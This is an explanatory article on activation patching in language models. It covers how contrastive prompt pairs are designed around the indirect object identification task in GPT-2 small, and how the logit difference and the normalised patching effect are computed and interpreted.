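# Contrastive prompt pairs and the logit difference in activation patching experiments

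## Activation patching and the task that made the method standard

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of its internal values from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. Most work using it concerns language models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it, and warn that some researchers use "causal tracing" only for one specific variant.

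### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, about 50,000 entries. It predicts the next token by computing a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token with a higher logit always gets a higher probability, but the size of that probability also depends on all the other logits.

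Modern language models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers called the token's embedding) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. At any depth, the vector at a given position is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers use it to pass information to one another.

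A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions, and in GPT-style models they can only look backwards, from a token to the ones before it. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and moves nothing. If h is the residual stream at some position, a the summed output of the heads and m the output of the MLP, then layer l computes

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

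After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and applies a linear map to turn it into logits. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used throughout this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads each and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Researchers name a head by its layer and number, counting both from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

Each of these intermediate values is an activation, such as the residual stream at one position, the output of one head, or the value of a single neuron in an MLP. A circuit is a set of components that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Nanda acknowledges in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the term is fuzzy. In practice, almost every component contributes a little to almost everything, so researchers use patching to find the ones that contribute a lot.

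### Three runs and a sweep

Neel Nanda, who wrote the TransformerLens software library that many of these experiments use, gives a worked example in *Attribution Patching*. The clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt is identical except that Mary gives the bag, which makes "John" the right answer. The experiment measures the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It takes three runs.

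1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the clean prompt and store all its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, which should now favour "John".
3. **Patched run.** Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but stop at one layer and one position, overwrite the activation there with the stored clean one, and let the computation carry on. Record the logit difference once more.

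If patching moves the model's prediction back towards "Mary", the activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers learn little from one patch, so they repeat the patched run for every layer and position and plot the results as a grid. The sentence has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a single pair of prompts requires 168 patched runs.

Some of the grid is predictable. Patching a position before the second clause does nothing, because the two prompts are identical up to there and attention heads cannot use later tokens. At the start of the network, only the position where the prompts differ can matter, and at the end only the final token can, because the model makes its prediction there. In the layers between, Nanda found that the decisive information stays at the changed name until about layers 7 and 8, then moves directly to the final token.

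The grid shows where information is located, but not what the model computes from it. The model might detect at the changed name that this name has occurred before and pass that fact forward, or it might pass the name itself forward and check for repetition at the end. Either mechanism would produce the same grid. The grid also doesn't show anything the two prompts share, such as how the model determines that the next word should be a name at all.

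### Denoising and noising

In the example, Nanda copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour, a method interpretability researchers call denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that these are different tests, because denoising shows that an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising shows that it is necessary to maintain it.

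Their illustration is a hypothetical circuit with three components, A, B and C, of which only C connects to the output. Suppose first that C fires only when A and B are both on. In the corrupted run both are off. Denoising A switches A on, but B is still off, so C stays off and the output does not change. The same happens with B. In the clean run both are on, so noising either one switches C off and breaks the output.

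Suppose instead that C fires when at least one of A and B is on. Denoising A alone is enough to restore the output. But noising A alone has no effect, because B is still on and keeps C firing.

| Circuit | Components that denoising finds | Components that noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B, C |
| C = A OR B | A, B, C | C |

The table assumes that the researcher patches one component at a time, as in a sweep. In real transformers, components that depend on one another in series behave like AND gates, and redundant components that can stand in for each other behave like OR gates.

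A component's depth also affects whether noising or denoising finds it, so a component that shows no effect in one direction may still be essential. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean value already reflects the earlier components, so restoring it is enough to restore the answer. Restoring only the head is not enough, because the word "Peace" is still missing.

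### From minimal pairs to causal tracing

The practice of changing one thing and holding the rest fixed comes from linguistics. Phonologists show that two sounds are distinct in a language by finding a minimal pair, such as "let" and "lit", where swapping one sound for the other changes the meaning. Computational linguists later built minimal pairs of sentences to test language models, starting with subject-verb agreement. The largest early collection, *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs like "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges. Such tests measure the probabilities a model assigns but don't examine its internal computation.

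Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied the model's internals with a method from causal inference that separates direct from indirect effects. In the stock example, a drug affects patients' health directly, but it also gives them headaches, for which they take aspirin, which affects their health too. A neuron or an attention head corresponds to the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find out how much of this shift passes through one neuron, the researchers used what is now called activation patching. They kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes in the "man" sentence, and measured the ratio again. For attention heads they used longer sentences, swapping "she"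 for "he", and found that changing 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144.

The three runs, as an explicit recipe, come from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where a model stores facts, for instance that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They used no second sentence. They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, enough to damage the model's answer, and then restored one clean activation at a time. Their measure was the probability of the right answer:

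indirect effect = P(answer, patched run) − P(answer, corrupted run).

The noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Restoring a single residual stream vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, so Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has stored about the subject. Researchers still use the procedure. For example, *Circuit-Diff* (September 2026) reproduced these maps on Gemma-2-2B, a newer open-weight model, to help choose which layers to edit.

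### Indirect object identification

The sentence about John and Mary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small by researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI). The first clause names two people. The second clause repeats the name of one of them, the subject, who is giving something to the other, and the model has to supply the other person's name. IO stands for the indirect object (Mary), S1 for the first mention of the subject (John) and S2 for the second. The researchers generated as many examples as they liked by putting random names, places and objects into 15 templates.

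A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and writing down what remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small does something close to this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

- *Duplicate token heads* act at S2, attend back to S1, and signal that the name has occurred before.
- *Previous token heads* copy information about the subject's name to the token just after S1.
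- *Induction heads* use that copy to detect the repetition by a second route.
- *S-inhibition heads* carry the signal from S2 to the final token and steer later heads away from the repeated name.
- *Name mover heads*, such as 9.9, attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.
- *Negative name mover heads*, such as 10.7, push the output away from that same name.
- *Backup name mover heads* take over the copying when the name movers are out of action.

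The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, exactly where Nanda's sweep shows the information jumping to the final token.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a refinement in which the patched activation reaches only chosen later components. They took the replacement activations from ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name is repeated. This is noising, which can understate the importance of heads that have backups. The name movers and their backups form an OR gate, meaning that either group is enough to produce the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference therefore fell by only 5%.

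If the account is right that the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name too should cause more errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the clauses. The share of cases in which the model predicted the subject over the indirect object rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. The account is still incomplete. The study left out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all of them after the first layer are disabled. The researchers also could not fully explain why the negative heads exist, but guessed that they hedge against confident mistakes.

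IOI became the standard teaching example. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that introduces newcomers to the library, is built around replicating it. Nanda says the task was so tractable because it has a logical solution, templates supply endless data, there are two obvious answers to compare, and changing one name reverses which of them is right. Nanda also concedes that the researchers picked a toy problem because it was easy to interpret, and expects other tasks to be notably harder. A first look at the larger GPT-2 medium supported this expectation. As in the smaller model, only a few heads affected the output directly, but some of them did not attend to the two names.

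Before studying the model's internals, Wang and colleagues measured how well it does the task. Over 100,000 examples, the mean logit difference between IO and S was 3.56, and the model ranked IO above S 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of IO was only 49%. These figures are compatible because most of the remaining probability goes to words other than the two names. The model's score on the task can therefore be almost perfect or about one half, depending on the measure.

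Before running a patching experiment, a researcher must therefore choose which pair of prompts to compare and which metric to measure. Vig and colleagues swapped a word and measured a ratio of probabilities. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with noise and measured a single probability, while Wang and colleagues sampled three unrelated names and measured the difference between two logits.

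## Designing the prompt pair

Patching changes a run only by the difference between two activations. If a component takes the value a(clean) on one prompt and a(corrupted) on the other, denoising sets it to

a(corrupted) + [a(clean) − a(corrupted)].

Patching a component has no effect if its activation is the same on both prompts, however much the component contributes to the answer. A patching experiment can therefore find only components that carry the difference between the two prompts.

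Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", to show that the choice of the other prompt determines what patching locates. The model's activations on this prompt reflect that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the processing of the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the processing of the language. To find the part that determines which attribute the model recalls, a researcher could keep the Colosseum in both prompts and ask for its city in one and its country in the other. A pair of prompts about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead will reveal components that handle the two people, but not those that recognise political leaders or make the answer a country.

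### One circuit among many

Nanda argues for close pairs on the view that a model contains a huge number of circuits, many of them active on any input. Some are common, such as one that capitalises words after a full stop. Others are very rare. GPT-2 small, for example, has neurons for tokens in the terms and conditions footer of Etsy, an online marketplace. Switching off a component disturbs every active circuit that uses it, so the researcher can't tell which of them changed the output. Two IOI sentences that differ in one name activate most of these circuits in the same way. Patching between them leaves the shared circuits unchanged and isolates the one that chooses the name, so the researcher doesn't have to understand the others first.

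The drawback, as Nanda acknowledges, is that the results apply to only one distribution of prompts. A head that copies names in IOI sentences could do something unrelated in other text. Nanda's example comes from Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak's study of a small four-layer model that completes Python docstrings. One head works as an induction head in one part of the circuit and as a previous token head in another. On a narrower set of prompts, it could easily have looked like a plain induction head, but it does badly on the usual test for induction heads, detecting repetition in random tokens.

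Nanda distinguishes between findings that are too specific and findings that are incomplete. Early research on induction heads missed some of what the heads do, but it was fairly general because the researchers tested their predictions on random tokens and across the training data. The IOI study describes its circuit in much more detail, but only for one kind of sentence.

### Six corruptions of one sentence

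In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to a store and John gives somebody a bottle of milk. The text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". The table lists only the three names in order, so the clean prompt appears as John, Mary, John. Five of the corruptions come from Heimersheim and Nanda, and the one that swaps only the first two names comes from the TransformerLens notebook.

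| Change | Names in the corrupted prompt | Its right answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap S2 | John, Mary, Mary | John | The name and the position of the indirect object, together |
| Swap the first two names | Mary, John, John | Mary | The position but not the name |
| Swap the first two names and S2 | Mary, John, Mary | John | The name but not the position |
| New names in the same pattern | Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | Where the model represents the names |
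| New third name | John, Mary, Alice | None | The fact that a name repeats at all |
| ABC prompt | Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | Every component relevant to the task |

Swapping S2 is the usual starting point. It filters out components that recognise the task, predict a name rather than "the" or "her", or identify John and Mary as names. But as the TransformerLens notebook points out, it also hides things that matter to the task, such as how the model locates the names and the fact that name mover heads copy whatever they attend to.

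The swap also changes the right answer from "Mary", the later of the two names, to "John", the earlier one. Patching would therefore give the same result for a head that signals "avoid John" and a head that signals "avoid the first name".

Using further prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads signal both which name is repeated and where it stands, and that the position signal has the greater effect. To find the source of the position signal, they patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from sentences where the repeated name stood in a different position. The logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different name in the same position, it dropped less than 8% as much. The earlier heads therefore pass on the position of the repeated name and almost nothing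 about which name it is.

Swapping only the first two names leaves "Mary" as the right answer, so the clean and corrupted runs score about the same and there is nothing to restore. Researchers instead look for patches that break the answer. For example, patching in a position signal from one prompt should steer the name movers to the wrong name in the other.

Wang and colleagues also used ABC prompts to disable heads. They replaced each head's output with an average over many ABC prompts, which removes the signal that a name has repeated. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would still contain that signal, because every such sentence repeats a name, so a head that supplies it would seem to be disabled while still supplying it.

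### Tokens and positions

Before building pairs, a researcher should check that the model can do the task. In the TransformerLens notebook, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 70% on one prompt and "John" under 5%, though a careful check would average over many prompts. A researcher can also discard the prompts the model gets wrong. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) did this with a set of 200 arithmetic problems they gave to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

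Each answer should be a single token, because a logit scores one token. If a name splits into two tokens, the logit of the first gives little information about the whole name. Spaces and capitals also change the token, so "Mary" with a space before it is a different token from "Mary" without one. Tokenizers also split large numbers, so Zhang and Nanda drew numbers from 1 to 250 for addition and from 1 to 23 for multiplication.

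The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions. A sweep copies activations from a position in one run to the same position in the other. If a name takes one extra token in the corrupted prompt, every later word shifts by one, and a patch meant for "gave" inserts an activation from a neighbouring word. The simplest fix is to choose names with the same number of tokens. The notebook also suggests adding filler words or newlines at the start, or padding the shorter prompt on the left so that the final tokens line up. Padding aligns only the words after the mismatch, which is enough for reading the final logits but not for a full sweep.

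Averaging activations raises the same issue because a position might hold a verb in one IOI template and a conjunction in another. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged only within a template.

### Narrow pairs for exploring, broad ones for confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when a researcher is still searching for components, because a patching effect then has few possible explanations. Small changes also make denoising more sensitive. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, denoising missed the head that copies "Nobel" because the corrupted prompt also lacked "Peace". If the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head is enough to restore the answer. Noising, by contrast, tends to be too sensitive, and small changes reduce the number of components it flags.

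To test a proposed circuit, a researcher should instead use prompts that differ in everything the circuit supposedly processes. The researcher noises all the components outside the circuit at once and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour. If the prompts differed only slightly, this test would be too easy to pass, because components outside the circuit that process what the prompts share would keep working despite the noising.

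### Replacing tokens or adding noise

Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject instead of finding a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal length to make another natural prompt.

For factual recall, they assembled 145 pairs of equal-length prompts from the data of Meng and colleagues. They patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits the claim that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts, but with replacement the peak barely stood out. Noise gave peaks two to five times higher than replacement did, depending on how many layers they patched together.

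They also patched every attention head in GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts, corrupting S2 with noise or by replacing it with the other name. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name.

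Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model out of distribution, giving it inputs unlike anything in training, on which its usual mechanisms break down. They looked for signs of this in the name movers, whose attention to the indirect object averaged 0.58 on clean prompts. Replacement preserved this pattern, with the two names' roles swapped. Under noise, attention to the indirect object fell to 0.26, and attention to S1 was 0.21.

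The even split is weak evidence on its own, because a model that had lost the information about which name repeats would favour neither name, even if its machinery were intact. Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence by restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads. This recovered 1.04 of the original logit difference under replacement, which is full recovery, but only 0.49 under noise. The restored signal should have been enough to steer the name movers, so the noise was probably reaching them by other routes. The behaviour of head 0.10 also fits this explanation. It is in the first layer, where it reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention from S2 to S1 largely disappeared.

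Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. It comes from one task in one small model, and they don't claim that the results of noising are illusory. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate peaks. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. When GPT-2 small had to complete a date range with a later year, replacement mostly found heads that earlier studies had identified, while noise gave scattered results.

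Heimersheim and Nanda also report that the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption when the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens whenever possible and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists or the tokens won't align. The concentration of the factual recall results in the middle layers is therefore less certain than it appeared in the original maps.

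### Which token to corrupt

Even with replacement, the result depends on which token the researcher changes. Corrupting S2 revealed most of the S-inhibition heads but missed name movers 9.6 and 10.0. Zhang and Nanda then kept S2 and replaced S1 and the indirect object with two random names, turning John, Mary, John into something like Alice, Bob, John. With the logit difference as the metric, this revealed all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no other heads, so it missed all the S-inhibition heads.

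The results depend on which names the corrupted prompt still contains. Once "Mary" is gone from the sentence, restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect the name movers' attention, but they have no "Mary" to copy. Restoring a name mover's output supplies "Mary" directly. When S2 is the only change, both names remain available, but the model lacks the information about which one to predict. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise trying several choices of token. They also warn that patching one head at a time on S2 fell far short of finding the full circuit, which had taken path patching and extensive manual inspection to find.

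### The IOI circuit on other sentences

When Wang and colleagues inserted a second "Mary" to provoke errors, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as to S2. Their analysis of the IOI sentences and ABC prompts could not have revealed this, because neither set repeats the indirect object's name.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to the circuit itself on such prompts. One variant inserts "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, and another mentions Mary a third time. They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference for the full model and for the circuit alone, with everything outside it replaced by averages. They then searched for a new circuit on each variant.

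| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit alone | New circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI sentences | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

An algorithm that crosses out repeated names should fail when both names repeat, yet the original circuit did better than the whole model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits. The original circuit includes a path from the second "John" (S2) to the heads that detect repetition, but no such path from a second "Mary", because the original sentences mention "Mary" only once. Running the circuit alone therefore blocks the information that "Mary" has repeated, and the circuit suppresses "John" every time. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeated names.

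The new circuits contained all 26 original heads and all the original connections. They needed only 10 extra connections when Mary appears twice and 20 when she appears three times, so the original connections made up 92% and 85% of the new circuits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but the unmodified diagram predicted the wrong logit difference, 2.6 times the actual value when Mary appears three times. The variants also closely resemble the original sentence.

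Small details of the sentences still had a large effect on the logit difference. With Mary mentioned twice, the full model's logit difference was 2.83 when the indirect object came first in the sentence and 1.20 when the subject did. Using only one order in the prompts would have hidden this effect.

### When no minimal edit exists

IOI is unusual because changing one name reverses the answer and few other continuations are plausible. Many prompts allow a wide range of continuations, so changing the subject may not clearly change the next token. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, because they were training models to predict patching results and needed many examples. They started from factual pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". To both prompts they added the same list of permitted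 answers, including France, Italy and "unknown", and an instruction to reply with only one of them.

The list gives each prompt a definite answer and keeps the pair aligned. It also changes the task, because the model can select an answer from the prompt instead of producing it from memory. The resulting circuit may therefore not be the one that recalls capitals without the list. Li and colleagues also had to balance their data. Most patches left the answer unchanged, but patches at certain combinations of token and layer always changed it, so a model could have scored well by learning those combinations.

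Reward models are a harder case. They score a whole response with one number, which developers use to train language models towards responses that people prefer. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, takes its pairs from preference data. Each pair consists of the same prompt with a preferred and a dispreferred completion. These pairs already exist, but the completions can differ in wording, content, tone and length. When the lengths differ, the library cuts the source activations to fit and copies them over the positions that both sequences have. Positions match exactly within the shared prompt, but after it, a position in one completion has no particular relation to the same position in the other.

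Patching traces whatever differs between the two prompts, so such a pair should implicate the components that process the words themselves. Nadaf's results are consistent with this. On one pair about helpfulness, the largest effects in an 8-billion-parameter reward model came from the first two MLPs and the first attention layer. Patching the first MLP alone shifted the reward by 30.3 units, whereas the average gap between preferred and dispreferred completions in that category was 6.4. Nadaf interprets the early layers as carrying information that later layers cannot replace. But an effect that large suggests that the patch scrambled the response as well as transferring what made one completion better, and a single pair cannot separate the two effects.

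## The logit difference and how to compute it

Once a researcher has a prompt pair, the next step is to reduce each run of the model to one number. The usual choice compares the right answer, r, with one wrong answer, r′, which is normally the right answer for the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is

LD(r, r′) = logit(r) − logit(r′).

The researcher reads both logits at the final token and subtracts the logit of r′ from the logit of r. The difference is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to r than to r′, and negative when it assigns a lower one.

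### The log of the odds

Softmax sets P(r) = e^logit(r) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives

log P(r) = logit(r) − log Z.

The same log Z appears in the expression for r′, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

log P(r) − log P(r′) = logit(r) − logit(r′) = LD(r, r′).

The logit difference therefore equals the difference in log probabilities, which is the log of the odds between the two answers. The TransformerLens notebook prints the numbers needed to check this. On a prompt in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives someone a bottle of milk, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35. The difference is 2.74, and e^2.74 is about 15.5. The probabilities are 70.07% and 4.54%, a ratio of 15.4, which differs slightly because of rounding.

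A single logit is harder to interpret. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and because training depends only on the probabilities, training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. The difference between two logits doesn't depend on that level or on the two answers' total probability. "Mary" and "John" share about 75% here, but the logit difference would be the same if they shared 7.5% in the same ratio.

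### What cancels

Besides a name, the model could continue the sentence with "the" (4.67%), "them" (4.11%) or "his" (2.73%), so some of its components must favour a name over an article or a pronoun. If such a component raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, it has no effect on the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a main advantage, because researchers can exclude processing they aren't studying by choosing which logits to compare.

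The cancellation is complete only if the component raises both logits by the same amount. A component that adds 2 to the logit for "Mary" and 1.5 to the logit for "John" still adds 0.5 to the logit difference. A researcher who wants to know why the model writes a name at all needs a different contrast answer, such as "the", which has a logit of 15.38 on this prompt.

### Splitting the difference among components

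The logit difference also corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. The model computes each logit by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that token, called its unembedding vector. Before this step, layer normalisation centres the residual stream, divides it by its standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift. If the learned scale is folded into the unembedding vectors u, then

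LD(r, r′) = [u(r) − u(r′)] · x / σ + a fixed bias,

where x is the centred residual stream at the final token. Since x is the sum of everything the embedding, heads and MLPs have written there, the logit difference is a sum too. Component i contributes

[u(r) − u(r′)] · x(i) / σ.

Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution. Applying it to the whole residual stream on the notebook's eight IOI prompts gives an average logit difference of 3.552, the same as subtracting the logits directly.

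The notebook first applies the calculation to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. The model shows no ability to do the task until layer 7. Almost all of the logit difference comes from attention in layer 9, and later layers reduce it. Splitting the attention layers into heads shows that heads 9.6 and 9.9 contribute strongly in favour of the right name, while the later heads 10.7 and 11.10 contribute strongly against it. Head 10.7 contributes roughly −1.9, which multiplies the odds of the wrong name relative to the right one by about 7.

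The sum is exact only if σ stays fixed at its value from that run. Every component affects σ, so removing one would rescale the contributions of all the others. TransformerLens treats the fixed scale as an acceptable approximation, because σ depends on the whole residual stream while only a few directions usually matter for any one component.

A large direct contribution also doesn't mean that the model would fail without the component, since other heads can compensate, as the backups do for the name movers. Direct attribution misses the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which is on the name movers' attention, so finding heads like these requires patching.

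Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this additive structure makes logit differences a natural unit for transformers. For example, a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference on every IOI prompt, whatever the other components do. The argument fails for a component whose output depends on how large the difference already is, but they find it works well in practice.

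### Partial effects

Many components contribute to an answer, and often none determines it alone. The logit difference can show a component's contribution even when the model's top answer stays the same. If a patch raises LD(Mary, John) from −3.55 to −1, the model still ranks "John" above "Mary", but the odds in favor of "John" have fallen from about 35:1 to less than 3:1.

This is useful in a sweep, where the researcher is looking for components that contribute to the behaviour and doesn't expect one patch to restore it. But either a higher "Mary" logit or a lower "John" logit could have caused the change, so the researcher should also check the two logits separately.

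### Averaging out a preference for one name

A model may give one name a higher logit than another for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small's final layer normalisation raises the logit of "John" relative to "Mary" by about 1, roughly a third of the typical logit difference on this task.

The notebook controls for such preferences by using each of its four sentences twice. "When Dan and Sid went to the shops, Sid gave an apple to" should end with "Dan", and the version in which Dan gives the apple should end with "Sid". The table shows the correct name's logit minus the incorrect name's.

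| Names in order | First name is right | Second name is right | Average | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary | 3.202 | 3.337 | 3.27 | 0.07 |
| Tom, James | 2.709 | 3.797 | 3.25 | 0.54 |
| Dan, Sid | 1.720 | 5.281 | 3.50 | 1.78 |
| Martin, Amy | 2.601 | 5.767 | 4.18 | 1.58 |

On the Dan and Sid prompts alone, the model could seem three times as good at the task when the answer is "Sid". Suppose instead that the task contributes the same amount t to both versions, and that a fixed bias b always favours "Sid". Then

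t − b = 1.720 and t + b = 5.281,

which gives t = 3.50 and b = 1.78. Averaging the two versions removes b and leaves t. The eight values range from 1.72 to 5.77, but the four averages lie between 3.25 and 4.18. Their mean is 3.552.

The calculation assumes that the bias adds to the task signal. A circuit that worked better when the answer was "Sid" would produce the same two measurements. The bias might also have little to do with the names, because the model did better in all four sentences when the second name was right. Four sentences are too few to establish a preference for the later name, but such a preference could explain why the results for John and Mary are nearly equal despite the built-in bias towards "John". A researcher would also need to reverse the names in the first clause to distinguish a preference for certain names from a preference for the later name.

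### The normalised patching effect

A patched logit difference of 1.4 is hard to interpret without the values for the clean and corrupted runs. Researchers therefore rescale it:

normalised patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

All three terms use the same two answers in the same order. The corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1, so a patch that has no effect scores 0 in denoising and 1 in noising.

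In the TransformerLens notebook, the average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted prompts. The averages differ only in sign because the corrupted set contains the same eight prompts, swapped within each pair but still scored against the clean answers. The denominator is therefore 7.10. A patch that brings the average to 1.42 scores 4.97 / 7.10 = 0.7, and one that gives the two names equal logits on average scores 0.5.

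For a single pair, the model's preference can change at a different point. With "Dan" as the clean answer, LD(Dan, Sid) is 1.720 in the clean run and −5.281 in the corrupted run, so the model prefers "Dan" only when the normalised effect exceeds 5.281 / 7.001, or 0.75. A fixed bias towards "Sid" moves this threshold but doesn't distort the normalised effect, because it cancels in both the numerator and the denominator.

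Values below 0 or above 1 are legitimate. A value below 0 means the patch pushed the model further from the clean answer. If a patch in the notebook's experiment lowered the average from −3.55 to −4.26, it would score −0.1. Restoring a negative head could do this. A value above 1 means the patched model favours the clean answer more strongly than the clean run does. This can happen when a patch restores the helpful heads without the negative ones, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can make an incomplete circuit look like a full recovery.

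### Small denominators

The normalised effect is unstable when the clean and corrupted runs have similar logit differences. A change of 0.2 is under 3% of the notebook's denominator of 7.10, but if the clean run scored 0.30 and the corrupted run 0.20, the same change would produce an effect of 2. If noise reversed the order of the two scores, the effect would change sign. When a researcher normalises each pair separately and then averages, a few such pairs can dominate the average. The notebook avoids this by averaging the logit differences first and dividing once.

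Another solution is to discard the unstable pairs, whose denominators are small. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, when they tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, uses running counts to predict the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones. Their clean and corrupted prompts had different counts, but sequences with similar proportions of ones should lead to similar predictions, so the denominator can be small. They generated 256 pairs and kept 229.

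On the remaining pairs, patching the full activation vector at layer 26 restored 0.928 of the logit difference. Patching only a small set of directions, fitted on separate prompts, restored 0.854. A random vector of matching size gave −0.027 (95% interval −0.079 to 0.024), which is indistinguishable from no effect. Controls like this show roughly how far from zero the result of an irrelevant patch can be.

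Filtering also restricts the average to pairs on which the model's two predictions clearly differ, so a researcher should report the cutoff and how many pairs it removed.

### More than two possible answers

Some tasks have several plausible wrong answers and no obvious one to subtract. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, to rate its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions. It had to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They adapted an existing prompt so that each class began with a different token, then measured

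logit(class chosen in the clean run) − mean logit of the other nine.

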